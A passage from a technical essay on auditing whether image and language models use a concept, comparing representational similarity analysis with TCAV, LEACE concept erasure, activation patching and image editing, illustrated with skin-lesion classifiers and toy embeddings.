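The experiments also expose a weakness in the noise ceiling. Networks trained on several hard features matched networks trained on several easy ones more closely than they matched each other. If an auditor had set the ceiling from the agreement among the hard-feature networks, an easy-feature network would have exceeded it without being able to do any of the hard tasks. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues point out that calling the variation two systems don't share noise can mislead, because some of it may be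 an important part of how each system solves the task. A ceiling set from agreement among dermatologists could mislead in the same way if they recognise a subtle sign in different ways.

Learning order explains part of the imbalance. Networks learn easy features first, and those learned first tend to take up more of the embedding. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was getting better at the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

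The rest of the gap comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. To decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. It can also check separately for the first without the second and for the second without the first. Both methods give the same answer, but their intermediate steps produce different distances between representations. The researchers therefore also measured how much variance was explained by any pattern among the four relevant entries, not only by whether the answer was odd or even. A large gap remained if the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared if the hard feature had been learned first.

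A feature present in 10% of the training examples also took up less of the embedding than an equally difficult one present in 50%, even though the networks got both right. A rare sign may therefore be faint in the model's embeddings even if the model uses it, and it also separates few pairs in the expert's RDM.

The imbalance does not always go the same way, so an auditor cannot apply one fixed correction for it. Lampinen and colleagues also trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial pictures. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, the family that includes ResNet-50, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned colour fastest. In pictures with three objects and simpler categories, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape, and the differences mostly faded by the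 layer before the output.

Most of these networks were small and trained on artificial tasks, which let the researchers be sure what each network computed. In larger networks trained on photographs, prominent features may more often be the important ones. Lampinen and colleagues cite work on such networks by Fel and colleagues, in which simpler features tended to matter more to the networks' decisions, though complex features still contributed.

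### Using information that nobody can read

In an extreme case, a system can use a concept without representing it in any recognisable form. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it and produces an encrypted answer.

In a toy version, the secret code is to multiply by 7. The numbers 2 and 3 become 14 and 21, a computer adds these to get 35, and someone who knows the code divides by 7 to get 5. Real schemes allow any calculation built from additions and multiplications, and they scramble the numbers so that similar numbers don't have similar encrypted forms.

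A classifier could in principle process a list of lesion features this way. Its decisions would depend on the veil exactly as before, but a linear probe would not detect the veil in its embeddings, and the distances between embeddings would be unrelated to the checklist.

A vision model is unlikely to learn the encryption method, which is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical limits like this may push learning systems towards simpler representations. The example shows that a system can use a concept even when the distances between its representations don't reflect it, but not how often this happens in practice. That depends on how tightly a network's task constrains its distances.

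### How much freedom a network has

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for a very simple network. It has two layers and no nonlinear steps. The first layer multiplies an input x by a table of weights W₁ to give the embedding, and the second multiplies the embedding by W₂ to give the output:

embedding = W₁x

output = W₂W₁x

Now take any change to the embedding that can be undone, such as a rotation or a stretch, and call it Q. Apply Q in the first layer and undo it in the second:

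(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The output is the same for every input, but the embedding is now QW₁x, so the distances between embeddings change if Q is a stretch. Tripling s in the four-image example was such a stretch.

The network can also carry information it doesn't need into the embedding, as long as the second layer ignores it or cancels it. Many pairs of W₁ and W₂ therefore do the task perfectly. Braun and colleagues group these pairs by which other quantities they keep small. Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in a table, and X contains all the training inputs.

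| Type of solution | What it minimises, besides the training error | Distances among the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing else | Almost any |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

To show how little the task constrains the general solutions, the researchers trained a network to place items in a hierarchy, then chose weights that arranged the items' embeddings in the shape of an elephant. The network still did its task perfectly.

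Least-squares solutions have exactly the same freedom. They minimise the size of the product W₂W₁, which doesn't change if the second layer undoes a stretch in the first. Minimising its size only affects how the network responds to input directions that never occurred in training.

The last two types penalise the layers separately, so the network can no longer stretch its embedding for free. The four images show what this does. Let the embedding be (ac, bs), where a and b can be any numbers except that a isn't zero, and let the output be c. The second layer then needs a weight of 1/a on the first number and 0 on the second. Over the four images,

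‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² = 4a² + 4b² + 1/a²

For the embedding (c, 3s), this comes to 41. The smallest possible value is 4, which occurs when b is 0 and a² is 1/2. The embedding then no longer contains the ink, and the RSA score for the veil is 1. By the same argument, a network that outputs s would drop the veil and score −0.5. Under this constraint, the distances do show which feature the network uses.

However, the two fixed geometries usually differ. In the hierarchy task, the distances with minimum representation norm reflected only the hierarchy, while those with minimum weight norm also reflected similarities among the raw inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore each have fixed distances that don't match perfectly.

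### Why noise in the weights matters and noise in the images doesn't

A network might end up with a fixed geometry because that geometry has a practical advantage. Braun and colleagues examined whether such a geometry helps the network withstand noise.

Suppose first that the noise is in the input, like grain in a photograph. Adding noise n to the input x changes the output by W₂W₁n. This change depends only on the product of the two layers, so stretching the hidden representation has no effect on it if the second layer undoes the stretch. Least-squares solutions withstand input noise best, and the distances between their hidden representations can be almost anything.

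Noise in the weights behaves differently. If the two layers have small random errors N₁ and N₂, the output becomes

(W₂ + N₂)(W₁ + N₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂N₁x + N₂W₁x + N₂N₁x

The second layer's weights multiply the errors in the first layer, and the embedding multiplies the errors in the second. The last term doesn't depend on W₁ or W₂ at all. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the average squared error over the training inputs rises with

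‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

which is exactly what solutions with minimum representation norm keep as small as possible. Only these solutions are the most robust to noise in the weights, and their distances are fixed.

In the four-image example, the output layer should give the ink coordinate, 3s, a weight of zero. If an error makes the weight 0.1, the ink raises or lowers the output by 0.3. If the embedding didn't encode the ink, no error in the output layer could make the output depend on it.

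Braun and colleagues found that some of the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset have almost arbitrary embeddings. An auditor therefore can't treat good accuracy on held-out data as a sign that the distances between a model's embeddings reflect its task.

The researchers also moved at random among networks with the same output and tracked their RSA correlations. The correlation fluctuated unpredictably when a least-squares solution was involved but stayed constant between solutions with fixed distances. Linear regression from one network's embeddings to another's, a common alternative to RSA, had a similar weakness, since the result depended more on the types of solution than on whether the networks computed the same thing.

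### From linear networks to real ones

Nonlinear networks, such as vision models, can also change their internal responses without changing their outputs. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until the hidden units' responses to 1,024 of the training images, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted digit for each training image did not change.

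*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It shows that a broad class of changes that preserve a network's function affect its embeddings only by adding new numbers, duplicating existing ones or rescaling them. For example, a skin model could gain a number that responds to ink but that the output layer ignores. It could also hold nine copies of its number for streaks, each with a ninth of the original weight in the output layer. The nine copies would affect the distances exactly as much as tripling the original number.

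Theiss and colleagues trained tiny networks to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Ordinary training produced six solutions in two families, and similarity tables from different families were almost uncorrelated. By adding units, the researchers could also make the tables nearly uncorrelated for networks with exactly the same function, or highly correlated for networks with different functions. The more units a network has beyond what its function requires, the more its similarity table can vary without changing that function.

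These results show which distances are possible, but training may not produce the strangest ones. The researchers produced the elephants deliberately, and before they altered the digit network, its distances followed the digits because they had started its training from small weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, seems to favour solutions with small norms, and many developers add weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights that also favours small norms. Theiss and colleagues also identify conditions under which minimising the norm leaves only one geometry, in which each feature's weight reflects its contribution to the output.

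That is the best case for inferring from distances that a model uses a concept, but the networks trained on easy and hard features are evidence against relying on it. The outputs for their two features were equally important, yet the features took up very unequal shares of the embedding. Lampinen and colleagues report that such imbalances generally persisted with weight decay. The exact guarantees also cover only networks with a single hidden layer. If a developer used strong weight decay, a high RSA score is probably somewhat better evidence that the model uses the concept, but nobody has shown how much better for a network as deep as ResNet-50.

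### What agreement does support

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines representational similarity as similarity on the task of reconstructing the whole input. Two representations that are similar in this sense are also similar for every task whose answer follows from the input. But similarity on one task doesn't imply representational similarity, because two models can both keep what a diagnosis requires and discard different irrelevant details.

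This guarantee covers the information available in the representations, but not how each model's output layer uses it, as the two models with the embedding (c, s) show. An expert checklist also leaves out much of what is in an image, so matching it guarantees much less than matching a representation from which the image could be reconstructed.

Prominent features often do matter, though. In the easy-and-hard experiments, the easy feature that dominated the distances drove one of the outputs. Networks that computed both features resembled easy-only networks because they shared part of their computation, but the resemblance does not show that they shared all of it.

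Prominence also affects what a new classifier learns from existing embeddings. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on a network's embeddings to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when both were weak predictors, but relied heavily on the easy one when both were strong. So if a hospital plans to train a melanoma classifier on a foundation model's embeddings, a high RSA score for a concept is some reason to expect the classifier to use it. A high score for ink would be a warning that the classifier may rely on ink.

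Agreement between separately developed systems is harder to interpret. The task may have few efficient solutions, in which case the match reveals something about how both systems work. Alternatively, every system may represent the easiest features most strongly, so that they agree on those and differ on the rest. Lampinen and colleagues consider both explanations possible. An auditor can partly distinguish them by checking whether the agreement extends to the difficult items on the checklist.

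### What counts as representing or explaining

Some of the disagreement is about what "representation" means. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a view they credit to the philosopher Rosa Cao, among others. On this view, a pattern of activity represents something if an observer can reliably decode it from the pattern and changing the pattern changes behaviour as expected. For example, reactivating the pattern for a stimulus should produce the usual response even when the stimulus is absent.

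On this view, the model that embeds (c, s) and outputs s doesn't represent the veil, however well its distances match the expert's. Saying that the veil is "encoded" but not "used" avoids arguing over the word "represent", but the evidence needed is the same. RSA can help show that a concept is encoded, since a concept that dominates the distances is usually easy to decode, but it provides no evidence that the model uses the concept.

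Philosophers of science set a similar requirement for mechanistic explanations, which explain an ability by describing the parts that produce it and how they interact. A network gives a mechanistic explanation of how people recognise objects only if its important parts correspond to parts of the brain and the causal relations among them correspond to those among the brain parts. Matching distances do not show that either condition is met.

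One reason is that the choice of distance measure can change which mechanism the results support. Choosing between correlation and Euclidean distance, for example, means guessing whether later stages respond to the overall level of activity. Ramírez and colleagues scanned a face-selective area of the human brain while people looked at faces turned to different angles. With correlation distance, the hypothesis that each neuron responds most strongly to a single angle fitted the results better than the hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image angles. With Euclidean distance, the two fitted equally well.

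Because of the mimic effect, matching distances also don't show what the parts represent. For example, an image network that relies on texture can match people who rely on shape if texture and shape vary together. Kieval argues that two systems' distances match because the same causal patterns link stimuli to mechanism in both, but the texture example shows that this doesn't follow from the match alone.

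Even if a network is meant only to show how recognition might work, it should narrow the possible explanations. Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, for instance, showed that neighbourhoods can separate by race merely because people prefer not to be in a minority, which gives researchers one cause to investigate. A network built with few biological constraints doesn't identify such a cause if one distance measure implies that the overall level of activity matters and another implies that it doesn't.

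This argument is stronger against neuroscientists than against auditors. An auditor isn't trying to explain a dermatologist's brain, so it doesn't matter that the network is biologically unrealistic. The auditor can also inspect the output layer's weights to see whether the overall level of activity affects the score, which is much harder in a brain. But the central point still applies, because a distance measure is relevant to a decision only if it captures differences that affect that decision. A modest check is to test whether models that are similar by a given measure also make similar mistakes.

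### Comparing decisions instead of distances

Another approach is to leave out the parts of the embedding that don't help with the decision. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, do this by reducing each image to one number per system, the decision variable. It measures how strongly the system's embedding favours one category over another. For two categories, such as cars and chairs, the method works as follows:

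1. Reduce each system's embeddings to their 25 main directions of variation.
2. Find the line through that space that best separates cars from chairs.
3. Record each image's position along the line. This is its decision variable.
4. Correlate the two systems' decision variables over the cars, and separately over the chairs.
5. Repeat for every pair of categories and average the results.

Each correlation covers images from one category, so to get a high score, two systems must agree on which cars look most like chairs, not just tell cars from chairs.

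Noise in brain recordings would lower the correlation, so Qian and colleagues split each system's units into two halves and calculate

corrected correlation = r(between) / √(r(A) × r(B))

where r(between) is the typical correlation between a half of one system and a half of the other, and r(A) and r(B) are the correlations between the two halves of each system. If these are 0.30, 0.90 and 0.40, the corrected value is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.50.

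A test of the method used recordings from two monkeys that had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. The monkeys' decision variables correlated with each other at 0.57. The correlation between a monkey and an image network averaged 0.29 across 43 networks, and networks that classified everyday photographs more accurately matched the monkeys less well. Raw pixels alone correlated at 0.15 with one monkey and 0.20 with the other, so some of the networks' agreement may come from simple differences in outline.

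RSA and decision variable correlation tended to agree on these recordings. But in a simulation, Qian and colleagues kept the relationship between two systems' decision variables fixed and added shared fluctuations unrelated to the task. The RSA score soon reflected mostly those fluctuations, while the decision variable correlation barely changed. In a skin audit, lighting that affects every embedding but no diagnosis could influence the RSA score in the same way.

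An expert audit could use much the same method. Dermatologists could rate how suspicious each lesion looks from 0 to 100, and the auditor could correlate their ratings with the model's melanoma scores, separately for melanomas and moles. A high correlation would mean that, within each group, the model tends to give higher scores to the lesions that dermatologists find more suspicious. It wouldn't show which concepts were responsible, since dermatologists might rate large lesions as suspicious because of their borders, while the model might score them highly because of their size.

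Decision variable correlation has another limitation when the auditor calculates it from embeddings. The auditor fits the separating line to the category labels, which assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its embeddings. For both models with the embedding (c, s), the line that best separates lesions with a veil from those without runs along c, even though one of the models does not use c. Using the model's output, as with the melanoma scores, avoids that assumption.

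## Testing by intervention whether the model uses a concept

To find out whether a model uses a concept, an auditor has to change the concept and see what happens to the output. The auditor can make the change inside the model or in the image, and the procedure is much the same:

1. Write down the expected change in the output before running anything. For a skin model, adding a blue-whitish veil should raise the melanoma score.
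2. Make the change on many images and average the difference in the output.
3. Make a control change of the same size that has nothing to do with the concept, such as moving each embedding the same distance in a random direction.
4. Measure the damage, meaning how much the change altered other concepts and the model's accuracy on tasks that don't involve the concept.

It's also worth running the procedure on classifiers for which the expected result is known. A positive control is a classifier trained to detect the concept, so its output should respond to the intervention. A null classifier, trained on labels shuffled among the images, shows how large an effect can arise in a model that has learned nothing about melanoma.

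To compare classifiers, the auditor has to put the effects of image edits on a common scale. Rahman and colleagues edited skin images and found that the largest response of a null classifier was 0.023 times that of a typical melanoma classifier. But the null classifier's output hardly varied from image to image. When they divided each classifier's effects by the standard deviation of its outputs on real photographs, the ratio rose to 0.47.

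### Sensitivity to a concept direction

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a common way to link a model's output to a named concept. The auditor collects images that show the concept and images that don't, and trains a linear classifier to separate their embeddings. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. Some versions simply subtract one group's average embedding from the other's, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes. Then

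sensitivity for an image = (gradient of the output at that image) · CAV

TCAV score = share of the class's images with a sensitivity above zero

The gradient lists how fast the output would rise if each number in the embedding increased slightly. The auditor compares the score with scores for CAVs trained on random sets of images.

TCAV uses a gradient to predict the effect of a tiny step along the CAV, without taking that step. A full change in the concept could have quite a different effect if the later layers aren't linear. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, therefore gives TCAV too much credit by listing causal probing among its strengths.

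The score also discards the size of the sensitivity. Take the two models that share the embedding (c, s), where c codes the veil and s the ink. The first model outputs c and the second outputs s. Suppose sampling error tilts the CAV for the veil from (1, 0) to about (0.99, 0.10). The sensitivity is then 0.99 for every image in the first model and 0.10 for every image in the second, so both get a TCAV score of 1. A tilt the other way would give the second model a score of 0. *α-TCAV* (2026) identifies this all-or-nothing count as a source of large variance. Averaging over several CAVs reduces this variance, but it takes more computation and produces underconfident scores.

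Rahman and colleagues tested TCAV on 16 classifiers, each of which they had trained to detect one known checklist item. Their own implementation of TCAV identified the right item in 11 of them. The implementation in Captum, a widely used software library, identified it in none of the three classifiers they tried, and 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1. Only averaging and a linear output follow the last layers of ResNet-50, so the gradient there is the same for every image and the score has to be 0 or 1. This can't explain every failure, because TCAV also failed on all four transformers.

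*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* fits its CAVs by regression on graded concept scores and ranks concepts by their directional derivatives. This ranking reflects the size of the derivatives, but it is still a gradient method. TCAV is probably most useful for choosing which concepts to test by intervention.

### Removing the concept from the embeddings

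A more direct test is to delete the concept from the embeddings and pass them to the later layers. Early methods repeatedly trained a probe and removed the direction it used. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from 2023, does this in one step. For a concept that is either present or absent, it amounts to this:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the concept z from the embedding x. Call the prediction ẑ.
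2. Subtract from each number in the embedding the part that rises and falls with ẑ:

erased embedding = x − cov(x, z) × (ẑ − average of ẑ) / var(ẑ)

LEACE makes the average embedding the same for images with and without the concept. On the images used to fit LEACE, no linear classifier can then predict whether the concept is present better than by guessing. No other linear method with this guarantee changes the embeddings less. New images may retain some trace of the concept, and a nonlinear classifier may still recover it.

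LEACE's guarantee can mislead an auditor who removes a concept, such as a veil, just before a linear output layer. LEACE forces the average output to be the same for lesions with and without a veil, whether or not the model used the veil. The auditor should instead compare each image's output before and after the removal.

Even that comparison can go wrong, because removing one concept also removes part of any concept correlated with it. Suppose 100 images include 40 with both veil and ink, 40 with neither, 10 with only the veil and 10 with only ink, so that veil and ink correlate at 0.6. Removing the veil turns the embedding (c, s) into (0, s − 0.6c). For the model that outputs s, the score of an image with both falls from 1 to 0.4, and the score of an image with only ink rises from 1 to 1.6. The auditor would see a clear effect of removing the veil, even though the model ignores it.

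He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict arises whenever a binary concept is associated with a binary diagnosis. An eraser that hides the concept across all images must then either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the concept readable among images with the same diagnosis. In the example, ink takes the place of the diagnosis, and the veil is still easy to read among the inked images because their second number is 0.4 with a veil and 1.6 without.

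One study examined chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax, which is air around a lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so the tube and the diagnosis often appear together. The study used LEACE to remove information about the tube from the embeddings of three models. Afterwards, a classifier could still detect the tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis, and a linear classifier for pneumothorax did worse. This drop doesn't show that the diagnosis relied on the tube, since some of it occurs because LEACE also removes information about pneumothorax that is correlated with the tube.

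Newer erasers reduce the side effect. SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the embeddings and the diagnosis. TC-LEACE, from He and colleagues, removes only the differences between same-diagnosis X-rays with and without a tube, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. An auditor could use a suspected confound in place of the diagnosis, but would need a label for it. In the 100-image example, removing the veil separately among inked and uninked images would leave the output s unchanged, as it should.

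Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from chest X-ray embeddings. Removal narrowed the differences between age groups in how often the classifiers labeled sick patients healthy. It didn't change how easily an attacker could tell whether a patient's record was in the training data. They had already found that the strength of a patient's demographic encoding predicted that risk poorly. On one dataset, all 72 associations between the two were statistically equivalent to zero.

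The age result is good evidence that the removed information affects the errors. It's weaker evidence about the original classifiers, because the researchers repeated the whole audit on the erased embeddings, apparently with newly trained classifiers. To test a model that a clinic already uses, an auditor has to keep the model's later layers fixed.

### Swapping activity between two images

In activation patching, the auditor runs a source image and a target image through the model, copies chosen activations at one layer from the source run into the target run, and then runs the later layers. If the target's output moves towards the source's, the copied activations affect the output.

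An interchange intervention swaps only the part of the activity that is supposed to carry one concept:

new activity = Q⁻¹((1 − M) Q × target + M Q × source)

Here Q rotates the activity so that the concept has its own coordinates, M selects those coordinates, and Q⁻¹ rotates the result back. In the embedding (c, s), no rotation is necessary. Copying the veil coordinate c from an image with only a veil into an image with neither veil nor ink changes (−1, −1) to (1, −1). This changes the output of the model that outputs c from −1 to 1, while the output of the model that outputs s stays at −1.

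Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching on a 12-layer vision transformer they had trained to count shapes. The model counted up to ten black squares and rectangles perfectly. In the simplest test, one image held a square and a rectangle, and the other held only the square. They copied the model's activity between its runs on the two images, one layer at a time. They also trained probes to read the count from individual patches and from the class token.

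| Where | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch showing an object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Patch showing an object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token | Middle | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token | Final | Yes | Yes |

The most surprising result came from the middle layers. Copying the square's activity from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square was in both images. The square's activity evidently contained information about the rest of the image. The effect was often incomplete. When the source had three objects and the target had only the rectangle, copying the rectangle's activity raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern over 20 pairs of images.

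An auditor who had probed only the final patches would have concluded that the model was using the count encoded there. This result comes from a single model on artificial images, but it shows that decodability doesn't indicate where to intervene.

Intervening in the wrong place can also hide a real effect. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using pairs such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Patching only the last token, the usual choice for language models, left 90 to 98% of answers unchanged. In some model families, patching all the image tokens reproduced 97 to 101% of the effect of patching everything, and in another it reproduced 70%.

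Medical images are harder to patch between. Huang and Chang could delete one rectangle without changing any other pixel, but photographs of two patients differ in many ways, and patching between them may transfer any of these differences. *V-SEAM* (2025) avoids this by editing an attribute, object or relation in a picture and then patching between the original and edited versions, so its results depend on the quality of the edit.

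### Editing the concept in the image

Auditors can test whether a model uses a concept by editing the image, without having to find the concept inside the model. The pen-mark study made its edits physically in 2019, and DeGrave and colleagues used generated images in 2023. Rahman and colleagues' more recent study is the most thorough test of this method on a dermatologist's checklist.

The researchers moved one of their image generator's seven controls from 0 to 1 and kept the other six and the random starting noise fixed. They then recorded the change in each classifier's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). A separate network, trained on expert labels, measured which concepts had changed in the images.

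Four controls (pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures) each raised their own item more than any other control did. But the pigmentation control raised the blue-whitish veil (7.2 standard deviations) more than it raised pigmentation (3.2).

The researchers tested the audit on positive controls, and the first attempt failed. They had trained a classifier to separate images with high veil scores from images with low ones, but the veil edit moved its logit by only 1.2, compared with 4.9 for the vascular edit. The classifier seems largely at fault. Almost no image had a veil, so the two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil score but by 1.22 in vascular structures. TCAV passed this test, but only because its example images for the veil had the same imbalance.

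The next attempt used pairs of images that differed in one item and were similar in the other six. The edits identified the right item in all 16 resulting classifiers, while TCAV did so in 11. The edits also identified the right item in all 12 classifiers whose labels came from the second network, though regression structures had too few pairs for this check.

The results for melanoma classifiers mean little unless that condition is met. Increasing pigmentation raised the logit in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset (by 3.12 on average) and in all six trained on another (by 4.01 on average). When each classifier's effect was divided by its own spread, the average was 1.01 for the six classifiers in the main analysis and 0.23 for 18 null classifiers, 95% of which were below 0.88.

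The results are strong evidence that the classifiers respond to the pigmentation edit, but weaker evidence that they respond to pigmentation itself, because the edit also changed colour. The researchers estimated that the change in pigmentation contributed 0.38 to 1.38 logits, depending on the classifier, and the change in colour contributed 0.38 to 1.40. Their measurements explained only 10 to 29% of the variation in the logits, so the classifiers could also be responding to unmeasured features.

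Side effects can also hide a model's dependence on a concept. The vascular edit raised the logit by only 0.29 on average. The vascular change itself seems to have added 0.40 to 1.25, but the edit also reduced other concepts, which lowered the logit by 0.12 to 0.77. An auditor who looked only at the total would probably have concluded that vessels hardly matter to the model.

The evidence is weakest for regression structures. The edit raised the logit by 2.17 in the first six classifiers but by only 0.53 in the six trained on the second dataset, and the effect was clearly above zero in only one of those six.

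### Benchmarks for concept interventions

Rahman and colleagues' matched classifiers work as a small benchmark because the right answer is known in advance. *LIBERTy* (2026) is a larger benchmark that tests explanations of language models against pairs of texts that differ in a known concept. With LEACE, it estimates a concept's effect by comparing the model's predictions before and after removing the concept. LEACE treats a value of 0 as the absence of the concept, so the benchmark applies it only to a disease-detection task, where a patient either has a symptom or doesn't.

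*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterVenchA, which uses interventions to test whether a concept extracted from one model works as the same concept in another. To check its scores, the researchers showed people images that strongly activated a concept in one model and asked them to choose the matching set from two candidates. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for concepts with good alignment scores as for concepts from models that had not been aligned. If people matched half of the unaligned concepts correctly, for example, they would match about 73% of the well-aligned ones.

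### When geometry and causal role part

Two studies applied both RSA and patching to the same language models. Neither used images or specialists, but they test more directly than the vision studies whether we can infer from representational distances that a model uses a concept.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They gave four models 1,050 prompts that illustrated one of seven relations, such as opposites, in one of three formats: English questions, questions in another language, or multiple choice. Each head got two scores:

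- Its RSA score was the Spearman correlation between the similarities of its outputs and a table recording which prompts shared a relation, whatever their format.
- Its causal score came from patching. The researchers scrambled the examples in a prompt, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The heads with the best RSA scores were mostly not the heads with the largest causal effects, although both kinds occurred at similar depths.

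| Model | Heads in both top 20s | Heads in both top 50s | Heads in both top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The longer lists overlap more than expected by chance. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about ten. RSA gave some indication of which heads mattered, but it missed nearly all of the most important ones.

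The heads that RSA selected also affected the model's output. The researchers gave a model a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty", then added the combined output of the RSA-selected heads from other prompts about opposites. The probability of "sweet" rose by 49 percentage points when those other prompts were in English, 54 when they were in French and 35 when they were multiple choice. The causally selected heads raised it by 56 points with English prompts, but with the other formats they favoured French words or an opening bracket. The RSA-selected heads had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a relation that is already present, while other heads set it up.

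David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, found a closer match between a model's geometry and what it uses. They told models that the days of the week came in a new, scrambled order and asked which day followed another. In Gemma-31B, the distances between the representations of the days correlated at 0.87 with the new order and at −0.03 with the usual one. The researchers then replaced the activity for the day in the question with the activity for a different day. The model always answered with the day that followed the substitute in the new order, compared with 14% expected by chance. Inserting a random vector of the same length in the same place produced that answer only at the chance rate.

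But the patch replaced the model's entire representation of the day at that point. As David and Fomin acknowledge, this shows that the day's identity matters, but not that the model reads the answer from the circular arrangement that RSA detected. The match was also worse in smaller models. Some formed a rough version of the new order, but patching worked only in early layers or under only one of the two orders.

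### Comparing networks by intervention

Interventions can also measure how similar two networks are. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) learns a rotation for each network that puts the activity affecting behaviour into matching coordinates. It then copies those coordinates between the networks in both directions, as in an interchange intervention. The similarity score is the share of interventions after which the receiving network behaves as predicted, using the direction with the lower share.

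Grant compared small networks trained to read a series of symbols and produce the same number of responses. Two recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one symbol to the next, exchanged information successfully at both their input embeddings and their running states. RSA gave a low score for the input embeddings, partly because it used Spearman's correlation. With Pearson's correlation, the score was nearly the maximum.

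RSA and CKA suggested some similarity between the internal states of a recurrent network and a transformer, but swapping those states mostly failed. The transformer recalculates the count at every step, so replacing its state at one step doesn't change the count it uses next. Both networks hold similar information at that point, but only the recurrent network relies on it.

An auditor can't use this method to compare a model with a dermatologist, because nobody can insert a network's activity into a person's brain. It could test whether two versions of a skin model handle the veil the same way, though Grant's experiments cover only networks that process sequences.

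### Activity that the model never meets

One objection to all of these methods is that the change may put the model in a state that no real image would produce. Its response might then have nothing to do with how it normally works.

Suppose an embedding has three numbers: c for the veil (1 with a veil, −1 without), s for the ink, and d, which is 0 for every real image. The output is s + d, so the model ignores the veil. An auditor searching for a "veil direction" might find one that mixes c and d equally. Copying the value along that direction from an image with a veil into an image without one changes the second image's c from −1 to 0 and its d from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, so the veil appears to affect it. Grant acknowledges that Model Alignment Search can't guarantee that it removes all such irrelevant activity, and keeps the swapped part small to limit the problem.

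The auditor can check for this by comparing the altered embeddings with real ones. Here d = 1 never occurs in a real image, so the comparison would expose the mistake. Making smaller changes or copying activity from real images also helps, although even a mixture of two real embeddings can be unlike either. A random change of the same length controls for the size of the change, but it wouldn't catch this error because few random directions would involve d as strongly.

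Edited images have a similar weakness. Rahman and colleagues' melanoma classifiers had an AUC of 0.870 to 0.913 on real photographs but only 0.629 to 0.677 on generated ones, so the generated images lacked much of what the classifiers use. The edits can still show that a classifier responds to pigmentation, but the size of the response could be quite different on real patients. No dermatologist checked the edits in that study, though DeGrave and colleagues' work suggests that such a check would be worthwhile.

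### Backup routes

An intervention can also have no effect even though the model uses the concept. Suppose a model stores the presence of a veil in two numbers and outputs the larger one. When a lesion has a veil, lowering either number alone doesn't change the output. Opiełka and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results, since the RSA-selected heads might be a backup that matters only when the main heads fail, and patching one head at a time would not detect that.

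When a model holds several copies of a concept, an auditor can try changing them all together. LEACE removes every linear trace of a concept from the embeddings it acts on, even if an embedding contains two copies. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) erases candidate concepts from image embeddings and runs the rest of the model to test whether a behaviour, such as recognising deer, remains. An auditor could use the same approach to remove several related concepts at once, such as the veil and blue colour.

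The layer at which a concept is removed also matters. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which withdraws visual evidence at successive layers, reports that image classifiers keep using cues after their removal. By a late layer, the model may already have converted the veil into general evidence for melanoma, so removing the veil there would change little. Editing the image avoids both problems because the change reaches every route from the start. If an edit has an effect but removal at one layer doesn't, likely explanations include a backup route, removal at too late a layer, or side effects of the edit.

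### Reading the score and the intervention together

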